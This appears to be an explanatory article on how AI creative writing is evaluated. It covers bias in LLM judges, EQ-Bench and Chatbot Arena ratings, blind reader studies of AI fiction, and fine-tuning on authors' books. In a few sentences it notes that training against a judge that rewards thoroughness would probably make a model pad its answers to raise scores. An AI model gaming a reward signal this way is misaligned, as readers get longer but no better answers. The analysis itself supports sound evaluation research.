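Rubrics made no difference to accuracy on creative writing, which averaged 58% with or without one. The best judge reached 64%. With only 263 pairs of texts, each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the ranking of the judges is uncertain. The median piece was only about 1,600 words long, so the benchmark doesn't test long fiction. Accuracy fell on longer pieces in several other tasks but not in creative writing, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the kind of judgement as well as the amount of text.

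Many judges' choices also depended on which text came first. The researchers showed each creative-writing pair in both orders and counted how often the judge picked the same position both times, and therefore a different text. GPT-4o-mini did this on 79% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62%, GPT-5.2 on 46% and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%.

A contradictory pair of verdicts is always right once and wrong once, so it counts as 50% accuracy. If DeepSeek always named a winner, we can work out how well it did on the other pairs:

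0.62 × 50% + 0.38 × a = 58.4%, so a = 72%

DeepSeek was therefore much more accurate on the 38% of pairs where it made the same choice in both orders. Kimi rarely contradicted itself, but the same calculation puts its accuracy at only 57%, so consistency doesn't guarantee good judgement. A developer can easily run both orders and discard contradictory verdicts, but should first check against human readers that the remaining verdicts are better.

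Model judges can also overrate an answer because it is thorough. In one example, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, but only a few sentences dealt with orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. Longer training against such a judge would probably add background material without improving the answers.

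### EQ-Bench and public votes

EQ-Bench is a group of public benchmarks that use LLM judges, and developers often cite its writing tests. In the creative-writing test, each model responds to 32 prompts three times, and a judge scores the 96 pieces against a list of criteria. The judge also compares pieces by different models, and the results become Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected win rate is

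P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale.

The long-form test has the model plan a story, revise the plan and write roughly eight chapters of 1,000 words each. This tests planning and continuity, which a short piece can't. But contradictions affect the score only if the LLM judge notices them, and POLARIS found that the weights given to the criteria can decide the ranking.

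The creative-writing test cuts longer pieces to about 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words, before comparing them, so that they don't win on length. This is fair to concise writers, but it removes the ending of a longer story. If the lighthouse keeper hears her brother in the last paragraph of a 1,000-word version, the judge never reads the contradiction.

Voting leaderboards use members of the public as judges. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, visitors type their own request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. Voters are not selected for their skill as readers, and they can vote without reading either answer to the end.

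Leaderboards can adjust for style by adding it to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ·s)

Here θ is a model's rating, s is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as length or the number of bullet points, and γ is the effect of that feature, estimated from all the votes. Suppose model A writes longer answers than model B and wins 60% of votes, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. If that much extra length would raise an equally good model's win rate from 50% to 57%, length accounts for 0.28 of the lead. The remaining 0.12 corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

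This adjustment makes it harder for a model to climb the leaderboard by padding its answers. It doesn't correct for features that nobody has measured, such as showy metaphors or a flattering tone. It may also overcorrect in fiction, where a longer story may be better because it has room to develop its characters.

### What blind readers have preferred

Studies with human readers can avoid these problems, but many use only a few short texts. An influential early example is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), which collected 16,340 guesses about whether a poem was written by a well-known poet or by ChatGPT. Readers were more likely to think a person had written a poem when it was by ChatGPT than when it was by one of the poets.

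In a separate experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. According to Nature Asia, those who were told nothing about who wrote them rated ChatGPT's poems more highly than the human poems. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts found ChatGPT's poems easier to understand and mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine.

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the quality of the poems. His judgement is compatible with the readers' ratings, since a banal poem can be easy to like. The model is now obsolete, but the result is still relevant because people who find difficult writing incoherent will give a reward model misleading information about coherence.

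In *Bot or not*, a later study from Villanova University, Sears and Weisberg had 1,498 adults each read and rate one short story by a person or by ChatGPT. Readers found ChatGPT's stories better written and more absorbing. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers'* (2026) puts the differences at 6% for quality and 8% for engagement. Every reader saw a label naming the author, which was true for some and false for others, although the study is often described as blind. Half the readers saw each label, so the labels shouldn't have favoured either kind of story overall.

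The small number of stories is a bigger limitation. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that there were only six, three by a person and three by ChatGPT. If the stories differed in quality but authorship made no difference, all three of ChatGPT's stories would still score above all three human ones one time in twenty by chance. Recruiting another thousand readers would make the ratings of these six stories more precise, but it wouldn't make the result apply to other stories.

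In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting 200 stories, half by ChatGPT and half by students who weren't professional writers. Each of 380 readers received one. Readers found the two groups of stories equally entertaining but felt less drawn into ChatGPT's, which the researchers traced to ChatGPT using fewer personal pronouns. Matching students at entertainment is a modest standard, and ChatGPT may not have fully met it.

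Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, made a much more demanding comparison, between ChatGPT-4o and the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia. Twenty people read three complete stories, one by Moravia and two by ChatGPT, each between 1,331 and 1,807 words long. But a reader who picked a favourite at random would have picked a ChatGPT story two-thirds of the time, and one story is a very small sample of Moravia's work.

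### Further training on an author's books

The imitation experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had more texts and a clearly stated readership. In the first part, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini imitated 50 authors, using the same instructions as the human writers, including 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. In the second part, for each of 30 living authors, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on that author's books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to write the original passage from the description. They left the test passages out of the training.

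Readers judged which passage was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The table gives the odds ratios, where anything above 1 favours the model, with estimated win rates for the further-trained models in brackets:

| | Prompt only | Trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, readers trained in writing | 0.13 | 1.87 (58%) |
| Quality, other readers | 1.82 | 5.42 (70%) |
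| Style, readers trained in writing | 0.16 | 8.16 (74%) |
| Style, other readers | 1.06 | 16.65 (80%) |

The odds ratios make the difference look larger than the win rates do because they divide the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human one. A 58% win rate gives an odds ratio of (0.58/0.42) / (0.42/0.58), or about 1.9, although readers chose the model's passage only about 1.4 times as often as the human one. The change among trained readers is still large, since the win rate for ChatGPT's prompted passages was 19%.

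This result suggests that the shortfall comes partly from post-training, the training that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, and not only from the limits of the model's ability. The prompted models were given 20 examples of the style and still wrote passages that the trained readers disliked. The further training was probably too small to teach a new ability. Its median cost was $81 per author, including $3 for generating text, which pays for about three million tokens at $25 per million. Models trained on authors with more published text did no better than the others. It seems more likely that GPT-4o could already write this way and the training replaced its default style.

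The experiment doesn't show which stage of post-training caused those habits, because GPT-4o had already learned from both example answers and human preferences. The remedy was supervised training on good prose, without any preference comparisons, so the result supports choosing better examples at least as much as it supports better RLHF.

The result also doesn't show that the model can write as well as the authors it imitated. The human passages were imitations too, written by current or recent students. The same 28 people were also the trained readers, and although they never judged their own passages, they may have liked choices similar to their own. The instructions also specified what should happen in each passage, so the models didn't have to find something worth writing about.

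The first part may also not have been truly blind. The AI-text detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3% of those from the further-trained models. The more confidently it identified a prompted passage as machine-written, the less likely trained readers were to choose that passage. Readers may have disliked the clichés in these passages, or they may have recognised the passages as machine-written and marked them down for that reason. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés explained 16% of the link between detection and readers' choices before the further training, and almost none of it afterwards. Some of the rise from 19% to 58% could therefore have occurred because readers no longer recognised the passages as machine-written. Asking readers to guess the origin of each passage after choosing would help separate the two explanations.

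### How a label changes the rating

People rate writing lower when they think a machine wrote it. In the poetry experiment, readers who believed the poems were by AI gave them lower scores on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who had actually written them. The Villanova readers gave higher scores to stories labeled as human-written. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments on this effect with 27,491 participants.

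Readers are also poor at telling AI-written stories from human ones. In the Villanova follow-ups, 905 people read one of each and did no better than chance. Those who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. A test may therefore stay blind if it recruits keen readers, but people who use chatbots every day may recognize the AI's writing.

Labeling a text as AI-written matters less in most RLHF. Both texts in a preference comparison usually come from a model, and raters know this, so any penalty for AI authorship applies equally to both. The label becomes a problem when developers compare a model's essay with a person's, or ask raters to score a single text. Blind ratings can't predict how much people will enjoy the writing in practice, because readers often know or suspect that a model wrote it.

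### From excerpts to books

Chakrabarty and colleagues used passages of 450 words, partly because that is long enough to show whether a writer controls voice and rhythm, and partly because they thought models could not yet balance coherence, theme and plot over many thousands of words without help. Their results therefore don't show whether a model can sustain a book.

Testing more short excerpts wouldn't reveal most contradictions in a novel. If two contradictory facts appear at random points in a 100,000-word novel, the chance that both fall in the same 450-word passage is about 1 in 220.

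Some differences between human and machine fiction also appear mainly in the structure of a complete story, so a reader may miss them in a single page. According to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind studied more than 50,000 AI-generated short stories. The models explained their themes too much and favoured tidy plots with a single thread, while human stories moved around more in time and had more morally ambiguous choices.

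The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) ran an informal blind test of very short stories with other successful novelists, including Robin Hobb. He expected human writers to beat AI every time at 20,000-word novellas. This is plausible but remains a guess, because he couldn't ask busy authors to write novellas or find enough people to read eight of them, which would take each reader about 15 hours at 180 words a minute.

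A well-funded developer could run such a test, though it would need human-written novels that neither the readers nor the model had seen before. Comparing 200 pairs of 100,000-word novels would take about 3,700 hours of reading, or $74,000 at $20 an hour. Skilled readers would charge more, but even at $60 an hour, the reading would cost less than half as much as a typical contract for human training data, by Lambert's estimate.
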